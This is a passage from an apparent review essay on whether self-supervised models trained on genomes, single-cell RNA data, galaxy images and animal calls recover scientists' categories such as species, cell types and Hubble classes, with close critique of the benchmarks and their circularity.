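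A gene can also have a different history from the species that carries it, so information about species can make it harder to rebuild gene trees. If a gene was duplicated long ago, an animal may have two copies that belong on distant branches of the gene's family tree. Both copies share the animal's general sequence composition, so a model that relied on composition would tend to wrongly place them together. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated species, which has a similar effect.

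The readouts also differ. Goodfire fitted a projection to the tree, while Ektefaie and colleagues used the distances unchanged. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because further training of ESM-2 with Phyla's tree objective brought no meaningful improvement.

### Whether bacterial species are separated by a gap

All of these studies take the division into species as given. Biologists often define animal species by whether two populations can interbreed, but bacteria reproduce by dividing, so this test doesn't apply to them. Microbiologists commonly compare genomes by average nucleotide identity, the percentage of matching letters in the parts that two genomes share, and put them in the same species if it is about 95% or more. GTDB uses a similar threshold. If few pairs of bacteria fall just below the threshold, it marks a real boundary, which would be a good argument for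 treating species as natural kinds, but if similarity varies continuously, the threshold is a convention.

In 2018 Chirag Jain and colleagues compared about 90,000 genomes and reported a clear gap in how similar they were. Of some 8 billion pairs, 99.8% were either more than 95% identical or less than 83% identical. In 2021 Connor Murray, Yingnan Gao and Martin Wu disputed this, arguing that uneven sampling could explain the apparent gap. Microbiologists have sequenced certain species, especially those that cause disease, far more often than their relatives.

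The 99.8% figure is weaker evidence of a gap than it sounds, because most pairs of bacteria are only distantly related and fall below the gap. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 species with ten genomes each, where every species has five close relatives that are 90% identical to it, 250,000 pairs of genomes would fall inside the supposed gap and only 45,000 would be within a species. Similarity would then hardly be discontinuous, yet 99.5% of the roughly 50 million pairs would still lie outside the gap.

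Comparing the number of pairs in the gap with the number just above it is more informative, but sampling distorts this too. A species with 5,000 sequenced genomes contributes about 12.5 million pairs above the threshold. If its closest relative has only two genomes, there are only 10,000 pairs with one genome from each species. The resulting peak and trough reflect what microbiologists chose to sequence. Jain and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out the most heavily sequenced species, so those species alone don't explain it. This doesn't show that the remaining species were sampled evenly, or that every group of bacteria has such a gap.

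Goodfire's measurements of distances in Evo 2 cannot settle the dispute. The study had only one point per species, so it could not compare the variation within a species with the distance to neighbouring species. The training data has the same limitation. According to NVIDIA, when the developers added newer GTDB genomes, they took one reference genome from each species cluster that had no earlier genome in the database. They also removed much of the overlapping DNA from environmental samples. These steps prevent common species from dominating the training, but they also remove many of the close relatives needed to tell whether there is a gap between species.

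A proper test would take equal numbers of genomes from many parts of a well-sampled group, without first sorting them into species, and look for a shortage of intermediate distances between their embeddings. The same comparison would need to be repeated with string counts and average nucleotide identity. If only the embeddings showed a gap, an obvious possible cause would be the way Evo 2's training data was selected.

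## Single cells: cell types

Most of the DNA that Goodfire sampled was not used to build the reference tree. Cell types are less independent of the data, because biologists usually define them by clustering the same kind of measurements that the models take as input. A match may therefore show little more than agreement between two ways of grouping the same data.

### From a cell to a training task

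Nearly all the cells in a body have the same genome, but a neuron and a muscle cell use different genes. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies. The laboratory isolates the cells, often in droplets, and labels each cell's RNA with a different barcode to record which cell each copy came from. The data for each cell are a row of counts, one for each of 20,000 or more genes. Most of the counts are zero, partly because no cell uses all its genes and partly because the method catches only a fraction of the RNA.

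Unlike the letters of DNA, the genes in this row have no natural order, so developers must choose a format that a transformer can process. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) describes how two popular models do this. Geneformer represents a cell as a list of its genes, ranked by activity, and learns to predict which genes belong in entries that have been hidden or corrupted. scGPT also uses each gene's activity level, sorted into 50 equal steps within each cell. It learns to predict the step of each hidden gene, at first from the visible genes alone and then with the help of an embedding of the whole cell. Geneformer has no separate embedding for the cell, so researchers average the embeddings of the cell's genes. Geneformer was trained on 27.4 million human cells and the largest version of scGPT on 33 million.

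For the reason given earlier, inferring either the cell type or the laboratory helps with both tasks. For example, if the hidden gene is the insulin gene, the other active genes show whether the cell is a beta cell, the pancreatic cell that makes insulin.

scGPT's developers claimed that cell types do emerge. In interviews that Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) published in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Bo Wang, one of those developers, said that the model accurately clusters cell types in zero-shot experiments.

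### How cells get their labels

To label a new dataset, biologists typically pick the genes whose activity varies most, reduce them to a few dozen principal components, link each cell to its nearest neighbours and run a clustering program on the resulting network. They then look for marker genes, which are unusually active in one cluster. For example, they label a cluster with high activity in the CD3 genes "T cells". The review *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics* describes this manual naming as slow and subjective, and *MapCell*, which introduces a neural network for comparing cells, says the clustering can be subjective too.

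A benchmark that scores clusters against such labels partly repeats the procedure that produced them. This particularly favors PCA, which was probably one of the steps. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* points out that the PCA workflow assumes cell states are linear combinations of genes, and that clusters can be wrong when this assumption fails. If a model avoided such an error, the benchmark would count its better grouping as a mistake.

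Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) found an example of this advantage in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*. They compared embeddings of cells from a fetal lung atlas, scoring each on how well it preserved the relationships between cell types. The BBKNN method scored highest, which they attribute to the atlas's creators having used BBKNN to combine and annotate the data.

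The circularity is only partial, because marker genes bring in outside knowledge. Immunologists knew T cells by their surface proteins and their role in infections long before anyone could sequence single cells. The names therefore refer to cell types that biologists have studied in other ways, but the boundaries between types and the number of subtypes often come from the clustering program.

Copying cell-type labels from one dataset to another makes the labels look more consistent than the evidence warrants. Many programs annotate new cells by comparing them with a labelled atlas. *Computational modelling of cell identity*, a review of such programs, warns that a mistake in the atlas's hierarchy of types can spread to the cells annotated with it. Two studies may therefore agree on a boundary between cell types because both took it from the same atlas.

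Some labels come from a different kind of measurement:

- Surface proteins. Antibodies attach to particular proteins on the outside of a cell, and some methods count these proteins and the RNA in the same cell. Researchers still choose which proteins to measure.
- Lineage tracing. Researchers insert a DNA tag that a cell passes on to its descendants, which shows which cells share an ancestor. But close relatives can become different types, and distant ones can become the same type.
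- Location. Researchers measure RNA in a slice of tissue and record where each measurement came from, although neighbouring cells are often of different types.
- Electrical recording. A fine glass pipette records how a neuron fires, then draws out its contents for sequencing. The work is slow, so these datasets are small.

If researchers can identify a neuron's type from either its RNA or its electrical behaviour, the type nearly meets the redundancy condition for a natural latent, with these two very different measurements as the two parts. A match with labels for such types would be much stronger evidence than a match with labels derived from RNA alone, but the main benchmarks of cell-type clustering use ordinary annotations.

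### Zero-shot tests of Geneformer and scGPT

Kedzierska's team tested whether the two models separate known cell types without further training. They compared the models with three simpler methods on five human datasets. One method only selects the 2,000 most variable genes and involves no learning. Harmony shifts cells in a PCA space so that batches overlap, and scVI is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct gene activity.

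| Dataset | Overlap with training data | scGPT compared with Harmony and scVI |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 12,000 | None reported | Better than both |
| Blood cells, 95,000 | None reported | Worse than both |
| Pancreas, 16,000 | Part of it, for Geneformer | Worse than both |
| Immune cells from several tissues, 330,000 | All of it, for scGPT | Worse than both |
| Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of many organs | All of it, for scGPT | Worse than both |

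The table compares methods by the average of three scores: silhouette width, NMI and ARI. For NMI and ARI, the team ran the clustering program at 20 resolutions and kept the one with the highest NMI. The labels therefore helped set the number of clusters, so the NMI and ARI values are best-case scores for every method.

Geneformer and scGPT generally did worse than all three simpler methods, except that scGPT beat all three on the smaller set of blood cells. scGPT also did about as well as scVI on three datasets when Kedzierska and colleagues looked at silhouette width alone. Training on a dataset did not reliably help, since scGPT still lost on the two it had trained on.

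The team fitted Harmony and scVI to each test dataset and gave them each cell's batch label. Biologists would use them this way in practice, but this favours them over the large models. The selected genes, however, beat both large models without batch labels. The result also doesn't count against recovery in general, because scVI learns without cell-type labels too. It is a small network trained on the cells in question, and it recovered the types better than a large one trained on tens of millions of other cells.

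To see what training had contributed, the team compared scGPT with a copy that had random weights. They tested three versions of scGPT, trained on 814,000 kidney cells, 10.3 million blood and bone-marrow cells, and 33 million cells from many tissues. Each trained version had a higher median score than the random copy, and the improvement was clear on the smaller set of blood cells. scGPT therefore learned something about cell types. But the version trained on 33 million cells did slightly worse than the one trained on blood and bone marrow, even for other tissues, so more and broader data did not keep improving the match.

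Batch effects explain part of the weakness. The pancreas data came from five sources that used different techniques. In a map of Geneformer's embeddings, the cells grouped mainly by batch, with little sign of cell type. scGPT's map separated some types, but batch was still the main pattern. Maps are weak evidence, as discussed earlier, but in a numerical test, batch also explained a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. Training would be expected to have this effect if knowing the laboratory helps to predict hidden genes.

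The scores for batch effects also call for some caution, because the selected genes scored best on every dataset without any batch correction. One of the two measures behind this score treats a silhouette near zero, calculated for batches within each cell type, as perfect mixing. Distances between cells tend to be similar in 2,000 noisy dimensions, which pushes every silhouette towards zero whether or not the batches are mixed. This probably explains part of the high score. Kedzierska and colleagues note that the ranking changed when they reduced the data to fewer dimensions, although Harmony and scVI stayed ahead of the two large models overall.

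The models may also have learned their training task poorly. The team gave them cells with no genes hidden and had them reproduce the gene activity. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the average value regardless of the true one, and did worse than a baseline that always predicts the mean. Using the cell embedding improved this only slightly. Geneformer's predicted rankings had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true ones. The models were trained mainly to fill in hidden genes, so a test of repeating visible ones may make them look worse than they are. If the test is a fair guide, the poor match with cell types is weak evidence about whether good prediction leads to categories, because these models did not predict well.

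Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, reached similar conclusions when they scored methods on how well they removed batch effects while preserving biological differences. scGPT beat Harmony on only two of 11 datasets. On average, only Harmony and ResPAN, another specialised method, improved on the raw data. An earlier version of scGPT, trained on fewer cells, again did better than the later one.

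### Thirteen models against PCA

Two models are a small sample, so the larger benchmark by Hou and colleagues is a better guide to the field. It covers thirteen models and more than fifty datasets. Thirteen of the datasets, including the six published after October 2025, were used to test zero-shot clustering of cell types against a PCA baseline (50 principal components of the 2,000 most variable genes). On the stomach cells mentioned earlier, only SCimilarity beat PCA, with an ARI of 0.68 against 0.65, and the best of the other twelve models reached about 0.57. SCimilarity also ranked first and PCA second in the test overall, across all thirteen datasets and all the scores.

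SCimilarity's lead does not count as a recovery, because its developers trained it on cell-type labels. Heimberg, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable querying of human cell atlases via a foundational model reveals commonalities*, describe training on 7.9 million cells from 52 studies whose authors had annotated them. The training used 50 million triplets of cells: an anchor $a$, a cell $p$ of the same type from a different study, and a cell $n$ of another type. The usual loss for such a triplet is

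$$\ell=\max\{0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss falls to zero once the cell of another type is further from the anchor than the matching cell by at least $m$. Since $a$ and $p$ come from different studies, the model also learns to ignore differences between laboratories. A second loss, which requires the model to reconstruct each cell's gene activity, uses no labels.

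SCimilarity's success shows that annotations from some studies carry over to others, which would be unlikely if every laboratory had drawn the boundaries between cell types arbitrarily. But most of those laboratories followed similar procedures, so it doesn't show that the boundaries are natural.

Like SCimilarity, scCello learned from cell-type labels. *Cell-ontology guided transcriptome foundation model* (2024) describes training it on 22 million cells with one loss that draws cells of the same type together and another that follows the Cell Ontology, a standard hierarchy of cell types. A "zero-shot" score can therefore come from a model that learned cell types from labels. Labels in training do not guarantee a high score, since scCello still scored below PCA on the stomach cells.

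Every model trained without cell-type labels ranked below PCA overall in the clustering test. PCA may have had an advantage because biologists used it to build the reference labels. Tests on tissue slices make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because their reference categories depend much more on location and on how the tissue looks under a microscope. On 12 samples of human brain, Hou and colleagues found that PCA again had the highest ARI, though only 0.19 compared with 0.18 for the next method. In one breast-cancer sample, only PCA separated invasive cancer from cancer that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. However, these measurements often blend several cells, and the models had trained mainly on separated cells, so PCA may have done better here because it adapts to the data it is given.

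The large models did better when the team supplied a few labels. In one test, a program sorted cells into five types, given one labelled example of each. Its accuracy averaged 0.54 with unprocessed gene activity, and most models did much better on the liver cells the team used as an illustration. With five examples of each type, the unprocessed data reached 0.88, and only five models consistently beat it across datasets: SCimilarity, scGPT, scFoundation, LangCell and UCE (Universal Cell Embedding). The models had evidently learned to suppress some of the noise that makes a single cell a poor example of its type. The team left PCA out because there were too few labelled cells to fit it. But PCA needs no labels, so they could have fitted it to the unlabelled cells, and it would have been a harder baseline to beat.

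Rankings also depend on what a benchmark includes, so a claim that one of these models "understands" cells needs to specify the task. CellFM is among the weakest models in the zero-shot tests by Hou and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues rank it in their top three because they also consider other tasks, further training and ease of use.

### What the scores reward

Wang and colleagues built a model, Islander, to exploit the scoring system and show how little a high score can mean. They trained Islander, a simple three-layer network, directly on the cell-type labels of each atlas. They then compared it with 13 other methods on 11 atlases containing more than 3.5 million cells in total. Islander came first by the standard set of 12 scores, ahead of Harmony, scVI, Geneformer and scGPT.

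Islander's embeddings were nevertheless misleading. In the fetal lung, subtypes of fibroblasts (cells that build connective tissue) form a continuous range, as do cells at successive stages of development, but Islander split both into separate islands, one for each label. The positions of the islands were also largely arbitrary. Across three training runs with similar scores, 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest neighbours of one kind of fibroblast. This happens because Islander is trained on labels, and once the types are well separated, the training target barely constrains which types should be close to each other.

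The standard scores don't reveal the problem because they measure only whether cells with the same label are grouped together and whether batches are mixed. When Wang's team scored the same embeddings with broader labels, such as one label for all fibroblasts, Islander fell to 0.523, below PCA at 0.557 and well below scVI at 0.701. A method that had learned how cell types are related should score well with both the original and the broader labels.

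The team also proposed a score, scGraph, which compares the distances between cell types in an embedding with the corresponding distances within individual batches. It penalises Islander's arbitrary arrangement. The team acknowledges that scGraph may favour embeddings that resemble PCA, because its reference distances come from PCA. scGraph also depends on existing labels to define the cell types.

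Heimberg and colleagues found a similar trade-off while tuning their model, SCimilarity. Giving more weight to the triplet loss improved the clustering scores, while favoring reconstruction made distances reflect finer differences in gene activity. They report that the triplet loss alone did not reliably preserve differences between tissues, or responses to disease, among cells of one type. They made separate versions for grouping cells by type and for finding cells in a similar condition.

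Clustering can also create boundaries where none exist. In 2023 Isabella Grabski, Kelly Street and Rafael Irizarry showed that widely used programs can divide simulated cells from a single population into several clusters. They developed a test that accepts a split only if it is clearer than random variation within one population would be likely to produce. When they applied the test to published atlases of human lung and mouse brain, they found several cases where the original analysis had probably divided the cells too finely.

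Clustering can produce a high silhouette score even when there are no gaps between cells. Suppose cells are spread evenly along a line and k-means is set to find two groups. It cuts the line in the middle, and the average silhouette is 0.63, which looks like good separation. If biologists then name the two halves, any model that preserves the line will reproduce the same cut and score a perfect ARI of 1. The model would have recovered the line correctly, but the two "types" would exist only because k-means was set to find two groups.

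### Cell types and cell states

Biologists usually distinguish a cell's type, a lasting identity such as neuron or T cell, from its state, a temporary condition such as dividing or responding to an infection. Both affect which genes are active, but RNA sequencing destroys the cell, so it can measure that activity only once. A dividing T cell may differ more from a resting T cell than two closely related types differ from each other, and the clustering procedure cannot determine which differences are permanent.

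A search by Heimberg and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a cell type from a cell state. They looked for cells resembling a macrophage (an immune cell that engulfs debris) that earlier researchers had found in scarred lungs. Their model, SCimilarity, found close matches in other studies of lung disease, which had given the cells different names, as well as in COVID-19, several tumours and, in small numbers, healthy lungs. It also found matches among blood cells grown in a three-dimensional gel, which the team confirmed in the laboratory. If ordinary blood cells take on this profile in the right surroundings, it may be a state rather than a type. But the profile recurs in many tissues, so it is unlikely to be one laboratory's invention.

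Errors shared by different models can indicate doubtful boundaries between cell types. Hou and colleagues trained the methods further on labelled cells, after which nearly all of them, including PCA, classified about 98% of test cells correctly. The methods largely misclassified the same cells, mostly from a few types. The team suggests that these types may be too similar to separate reliably, or that some labels may be wrong.

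Where cells vary continuously, ARI can also be low for a model that has learned the right structure. In the earlier example of the evenly spread line, suppose the labels divide the line in the middle. If a model preserves the order of the cells but stretches one end, k-means might put 60% of them in one group and 40% in the other. The ARI would drop to 0.64, although the model and the reference represent the same continuum and neither cut is more correct.

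A better test for a continuum is whether the embedding puts cells in the right order. For developing tissue, the collection date provides a reference that does not depend on clustering. Hou and colleagues found that most methods preserved a smooth progression in human embryos sampled from day 3 to day 7. Branching development was harder. In a dataset on mesoderm, the embryonic layer that gives rise to muscle and bone, PCA scored 0.95 for keeping neighbouring cells together, while the best large model, scFoundation, scored 0.72. But scFoundation was better at placing cells along the branches, and it did slightly better than PCA over all nine developmental datasets.

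## Galaxies: shapes and types

Astronomers defined the main galaxy classes by looking at photographs, rather than by running a clustering program, as was done for many cell types. They did this decades before they could map how the stars inside a galaxy move, so researchers can check whether a class based on appearance also turns up in measurements that nobody used to define it.

### How astronomers label galaxies

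Edwin Hubble proposed the basis of the standard classification, the Hubble sequence, in 1926. Ellipticals, at one end, look smooth and rounded, while spirals, at the other, have a flat disk with arms. Later versions added lenticulars, which have a disk but no visible arms. Some disks have a bar, an elongated band of stars through the centre. Irregular galaxies fit none of these descriptions. Astronomers call ellipticals and lenticulars early-type galaxies, and spirals and irregulars late-type, but these names refer to positions in the sequence, not to ages. A numerical scale, the T-Type, makes finer distinctions. It is negative for early types and rises through successive kinds of spiral to 10 for irregulars.

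Neighbouring classes blend into one another, and experts place the boundaries differently. In 1995 Avi Naim and colleagues compared six experts' classifications of 831 galaxies and found that two experts typically differed by about 1.8 steps on the T-Type scale. That difference is enough for one expert to classify a galaxy as lenticular and another to classify it as an early spiral, which has tightly wound arms and a bright centre.

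Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify galaxy images, provides far more labels. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Astronomical Images* (Hayat, Stein and colleagues, 2020) describes its second version, which collected 16 million classifications of about 304,000 galaxies. Volunteers first choose whether a galaxy is smooth and rounded or has features or a disk. Those who choose "features or disk" then answer questions about bars, spiral arms and the central bulge, while the others say how round the galaxy is. These questions already follow Hubble's distinctions. The project gives less weight to volunteers who often disagree with the majority, which probably makes the labels show more agreement than the raw votes.

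The resulting label is the share of votes for an answer, and it can be uncertain. In one random set of 256 galaxies, most voters saw a bar in 55, but more than 80% of voters did in only 17 of those. Hayat and colleagues trained their classifiers on all the galaxies but calculated the main scores only on those with a share above 80% or below 20%, so these scores cover only galaxies that volunteers largely agreed on.

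### What the alterations remove

Hayat and colleagues trained a network by contrastive learning on about 1.2 million images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, each in five colour bands. This method trains the network to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, so the researchers must choose alterations that they think should not affect the output.

| Alteration | What the program does | Judgement it builds in |
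|---|---|---|
| Reddening | Simulates a random amount of dust | Dust in the Milky Way changes the colours of everything behind it |
| Blur | Smooths the image slightly, by a different amount in each colour band | Sharpness depends on the air and the telescope |
| Rotation | Turns the image by any angle | Orientation on the sky depends on the viewpoint |
| Shift and crop | Moves the centre by up to 7 pixels each way, then keeps the central 64 × 64 | Exact centring is an accident of how the image was cut out |
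| Noise | Adds random variation of one to three times the typical spread of pixel values | Graininess comes from the instrument |

None of these judgements refers to spirals or ellipticals. Networks for everyday photographs often train with random colour changes, but a galaxy's colour helps to show its distance, so the team removed only the effect of dust. They left apparent size unchanged for the same reason.

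Hayat and colleagues compared sets of alterations by fine-tuning the network to estimate redshift, the stretching of light that indicates a galaxy's distance. The set without blur performed best. Labels therefore influenced the choice of alterations, but the labels were for distance, so they do little to explain a match with galaxy shapes.

The main readout was a linear probe for each Galaxy Zoo question. The probe for whether a disk was edge-on did well after training on only 256 labelled galaxies, too few for an ordinary network to learn the task from scratch. A network trained from scratch needed about 16 times as many labels to match the fine-tuned self-supervised network on the first question, whether a galaxy was smooth or had a disk. Because a linear probe in 2,048 dimensions can easily overfit 256 examples, only the scores on the fifth of the galaxies that the team held out for testing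 count as evidence.

The probe might still have relied on size, brightness or colour, which are all correlated with having a disk. Rescaling each colour band to the same maximum brightness made almost no difference. A linear classifier trained on raw pixels that UMAP had compressed to 2,048 numbers learned nothing useful, but this is a weak baseline because UMAP may have scrambled the information. Training a classifier on each galaxy's measured size, brightness and colour would better show how much of the recovery they explain.

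In *Self-supervised similarity search for large scientific datasets*, Stein, Harrington and colleagues (2021) applied nearly the same method to 42 million galaxies, with alterations that included small changes of size. Their search tool takes one galaxy and returns those with the most similar embeddings. Given a single gravitational lens (a galaxy whose mass bends the light of a more distant one), it found many others, although only about one galaxy in 10,000 is a lens. It also found rings and spirals. The team judged these results by eye, so there is no score to compare with a baseline. They also noticed that a bright star in the foreground could cause the search to return other images with bright stars. They point out that similarity may depend on anything the alterations do not rule out.

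### Camera faults among the learned features

Newer models extend self-supervised training to other telescopes and kinds of data. For example, *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra* (Cheng, Fouesneau and colleagues, 2026) uses both images and spectra from the James Webb Space Telescope. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) provides the most useful comparison with human categories. It describes a network trained on 3 million images from Euclid, a European space telescope.

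Wu and Walmsley used a masked prediction task, in which a program hid 90% of each image and a network filled in the missing pixels. The network did this with near-perfect accuracy, whereas professional astronomers in an informal survey could not correctly describe the galaxies from the same fragments. Wu and Walmsley then applied a sparse autoencoder to the network's embeddings and, for comparison, to those of Zoobot, a network trained on Galaxy Zoo answers.

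They scored each feature by its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any of 46 Galaxy Zoo answers. The table gives the averages.

| Features | Zoobot, trained on volunteers' answers | Masked prediction, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 principal components | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 5 most active autoencoder features | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| First 64 principal components | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 64 most active autoencoder features | 0.30 | 0.52 |
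| Random features | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In most rows of the table, the network trained without labels appears to match the volunteers' categories better than the network trained on those categories. But most of its strong matches were with answers that volunteers use to report a problem with the image, such as an overexposed star or a ghost (a stray reflection inside the telescope). When Wu and Walmsley left out the question about smooth and featured galaxies, the average score for the five most active features did not change, so none of the five got its score from that question.

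We would expect this outcome from the earlier example of the two instruments. An overexposed star covers many pixels, so representing it greatly reduces the error of a network that has to reconstruct the whole image. Reporting only the average correlation would have made these faults look like a recovery of galaxy shapes. The random features rule out chance, but the study had no untrained network as a control. The two columns also come from different sets of test images, so small differences between them mean little.

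A feature can also have a low correlation because it responds to something Galaxy Zoo has no question about. Some of Zoobot's autoencoder features responded to dust lanes in edge-on disks, or to ellipticals with bluer companions. A score based only on Galaxy Zoo's questions would count these features as failures.

### Groupings that depart from the Hubble sequence

Clustering can depart further from astronomers' categories than a probe can. In *Beyond the Hubble Sequence*, Cheng, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2020) trained a network to compress and reconstruct galaxy images in a single colour band, then clustered the compressed versions and obtained 27 groups.

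Their method repeatedly divides the galaxies into smaller groups, so the number of groups depends on when it stops. To choose a stopping point, the team rotated images and measured how far apart orientation alone could place them. They stopped dividing a group at about the point where further splits would sort galaxies by orientation. This rule is sensible and requires no labels.

However, 27 can't simply be taken as the number of galaxy types in the sky, because an earlier study by Martin and colleagues produced 160 groups from sharper, coloured images. Cheng and colleagues consider their smaller number more plausible, but that is a human judgement about how many types there should be. They also used Hubble types to fill the training set with equal numbers of eight kinds of galaxy. This seems to have mattered little, because a realistic mix of galaxies also gave 27 groups.

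When the team asked for only two groups, one contained mostly early types and the other mostly late types. This split matched the early and late labels for 75% of galaxies in the set with equal numbers of each kind and 87% in the realistic mix. By comparison, calling every galaxy late-type would be right for 62.5% of the first set and 77% of the second. The ARI for the first set, calculated from the make-up of its two groups, is only about 0.24. Training also favoured a two-way split, because it rewarded embeddings that formed two groups with a high silhouette.

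The two groups differed clearly in asymmetry, in how steeply brightness falls from the centre outward and in how unevenly the light is distributed. They differed much less in smoothness and in a standard measure of concentration, perhaps because the images were too faint and blurred to measure these well. They also differed little in apparent size and brightness, which suggests that the network was not just sorting galaxies by distance.

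The share of galaxies with bars differed sharply among the 27 groups, at 80% in one and 2% in another. But no group consisted mainly of ellipticals or mainly of early spirals, and two large groups, which together held a third of all the galaxies, mixed ellipticals with lenticulars. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the visual classes themselves are vague. That may be right, but another possible cause is that the network compressed the images too heavily to preserve faint disks. It described each part of an image with one of only 16 codes, because a larger set made the clustering worse, even though it improved the reconstructions. Another group contained many galaxies that were outshone by bright neighbours in their images.

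There is better evidence that the groups have some physical meaning. Their average stellar mass ranges from about 2 billion to about 90 billion times the mass of the Sun, and their average colour ranges from blue to red, although the network had no colour information. The paper also calls its classification more physically meaningful than any visual one. Its main evidence is that the averages of the 27 groups fill the gaps between those of the Hubble types, but any finer division of a continuous range would tend to do this. A fair comparison would use the same number of groups in each classification and measure how much mass and colour vary within the groups.

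*An automatic taxonomy of galaxy morphology using unsupervised machine learning* (Hocking, Geach and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that does not need a prepared collection of galaxies. It clusters small patches of a survey image, then groups galaxies by the kinds of patch they contain. After learning from one Hubble Space Telescope field, it separated early from late types in another. The patches covered several colour bands, and early types are usually redder, so colour may account for much of this separation. In a larger survey of about 60,000 objects, the groups broadly agreed with Galaxy Zoo but did not match its answers one for one.

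### Groups based on stellar ages and motions

Spectra contain information that a photograph lacks. They show how old a galaxy's stars are and how rich they are in elements heavier than helium, and small shifts in wavelength show how fast the stars are moving towards or away from us. The MaNGA survey measured spectra at many points across each of about 10,000 nearby galaxies.

Sarmiento, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing the Physics of MaNGA Galaxies with Self-supervised Machine Learning*, used five maps of each of 9,507 galaxies. One was an image, and the others showed the stars' age, chemical make-up, average velocity and velocity dispersion, which is the spread around that average. A large dispersion means the stars move in many different directions instead of circling together.

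The instrument was a serious obstacle because MaNGA observed galaxies with bundles of 19 to 127 optical fibres, which produced maps of different sizes. The team filled the empty space with zeros, and PCA mostly picked up the differences in size. When the team clustered PCA's output, a simple classifier given only instrumental and viewing details, such as the number of fibres, could identify the members of at least one group with 92–95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

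The alterations for contrastive training addressed this by resizing the maps by up to 25%, blurring them, adding noise, and flipping or rotating them. In a quarter of cases, they replaced the maps with versions from different software, and the image with an ordinary photograph of the same galaxy. This resembles the earlier remedy of pairing images from different telescopes. With three groups, the accuracy of the instrumental classifier fell to about 60%, while a classifier based on physical properties reached 89%.

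The team accepted a division only if at least 85% of the galaxies fell in the same group in nine out of ten training runs and the instrumental classifier did not exceed 65%. Three was the largest number of groups that met both conditions. One group consisted mainly of rotating disks that are still forming stars. Another contained massive galaxies with little overall rotation, known as slow rotators. The third held less massive galaxies that rotate but have largely stopped forming stars.

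Sarmiento and colleagues then rescaled every map separately, which removed absolute values and left only the pattern inside each galaxy. After this, only a division into two groups was reproducible. They identify the groups with star-forming disks and massive slow rotators, and the match is fairly good. The first group contains 82% of the galaxies previously grouped as disks, and the second contains 69% of those previously grouped as slow rotators. But the second also contains 65% of the earlier third group, even though those galaxies rotate. The instrumental classifier also reached 67.6%, slightly above the team's own limit.

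When the team retrained the model without the images, about 89% of the galaxies stayed in the same one of the two groups. This result is hard to attribute to visual convention, because volunteers have no long-standing habit of sorting maps of stellar age or velocity by eye. Without the age and chemical maps, however, about a quarter of the galaxies moved to a different one of the three groups, so the result does not show that motions alone are enough. Age was by far the best guide to which galaxies belonged to the star-forming group, while the two measures of motion mattered most for the slow rotators.

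For slow rotators, the motions of stars offer stronger evidence than a visual class would. A lenticular seen face-on can look just like an elliptical, whereas the orbits of a galaxy's stars preserve some of its history. Astronomers think slow rotators grew largely through mergers with other big galaxies, which would explain both their mass and their disordered orbits. Velocity maps are also limited, because they record only motion along the line of sight, so a disk seen exactly face-on shows no rotation.

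Even so, the groups may be sections of a continuum. Sarmiento and colleagues say the embeddings vary continuously and the division is not sharp. Agreement between training runs does not rule this out, because k-means would also divide the line of evenly spread points in the earlier example at nearly the same place every time.

Changing the measurement affects some Hubble classes more than others. The broad contrast between early and late types appears in single-colour images and, roughly, in maps of age and motion alone. The boundary between ellipticals and lenticulars is much less consistent. Cheng and colleagues did not recover it from images, and stellar motions divide the early types differently. In 2011 Eric Emsellem and colleagues measured these motions in 260 early-type galaxies and classed 224 as fast rotators, including about two-thirds of the ellipticals. Many ellipticals therefore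 have more in common with lenticulars than with the slow rotators they resemble in photographs.

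## Animal sounds: call types, individuals and species

Biologists could check call types by observing how other animals react to the calls, which may show which sounds the animals treat as the same. In practice, most reference labels for call types come from people who listened to recordings or compared spectrograms. Labels for individuals depend less on human judgment because researchers often know which animal they recorded.

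Call types may not be separate categories. *Finding Meanings in Low Dimensional Structures* (Valente, De Gregorio and colleagues, 2019), a study of lemur calls, distinguishes discrete calls, which are acoustically distinct, from graded calls, which have a less rigid structure. A clustering program returns groups in both cases, but the boundaries between groups of graded calls may mean nothing to the animals.

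### From a recording to an embedding

Most studies of call types first cut a recording into units, such as the syllables of a song. They then turn each unit into a spectrogram, a picture that plots pitch against time and shows loudness as brightness. Finally, a model compresses the picture into a few numbers or learns to predict hidden parts of the sound.

Cutting a recording into units already requires a decision about what counts as a unit. In *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires*, Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020) used a program that detects sounds between pauses and adjusts its threshold for silence until both have about the lengths the researchers expect. In *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires*, Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues (2021) describe a zebra finch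 that had learned two syllables from an older male but sang them as one. The team marked the syllable boundaries in these recordings by hand and treated the fused sound as a single syllable. Its embedding was not near that of the older bird's second syllable, but the resemblance reappeared when the team ignored syllable boundaries and compared short windows of fixed length.

The pitch scale is also a human choice. Sainburg and colleagues used the mel scale, which follows human hearing and gives more space to low pitches. By the usual formula, the range from 1 to 2 kHz gets about four times as many rows of the picture as the range from 8 to 9 kHz. They chose it because it had worked in earlier studies of animal sounds, but did not rigorously compare it with alternatives. Goffinet and colleagues used the mel scale for finches and an evenly spaced scale for mice, whose calls they analysed between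 30 and 110 kHz, above the range of human hearing.

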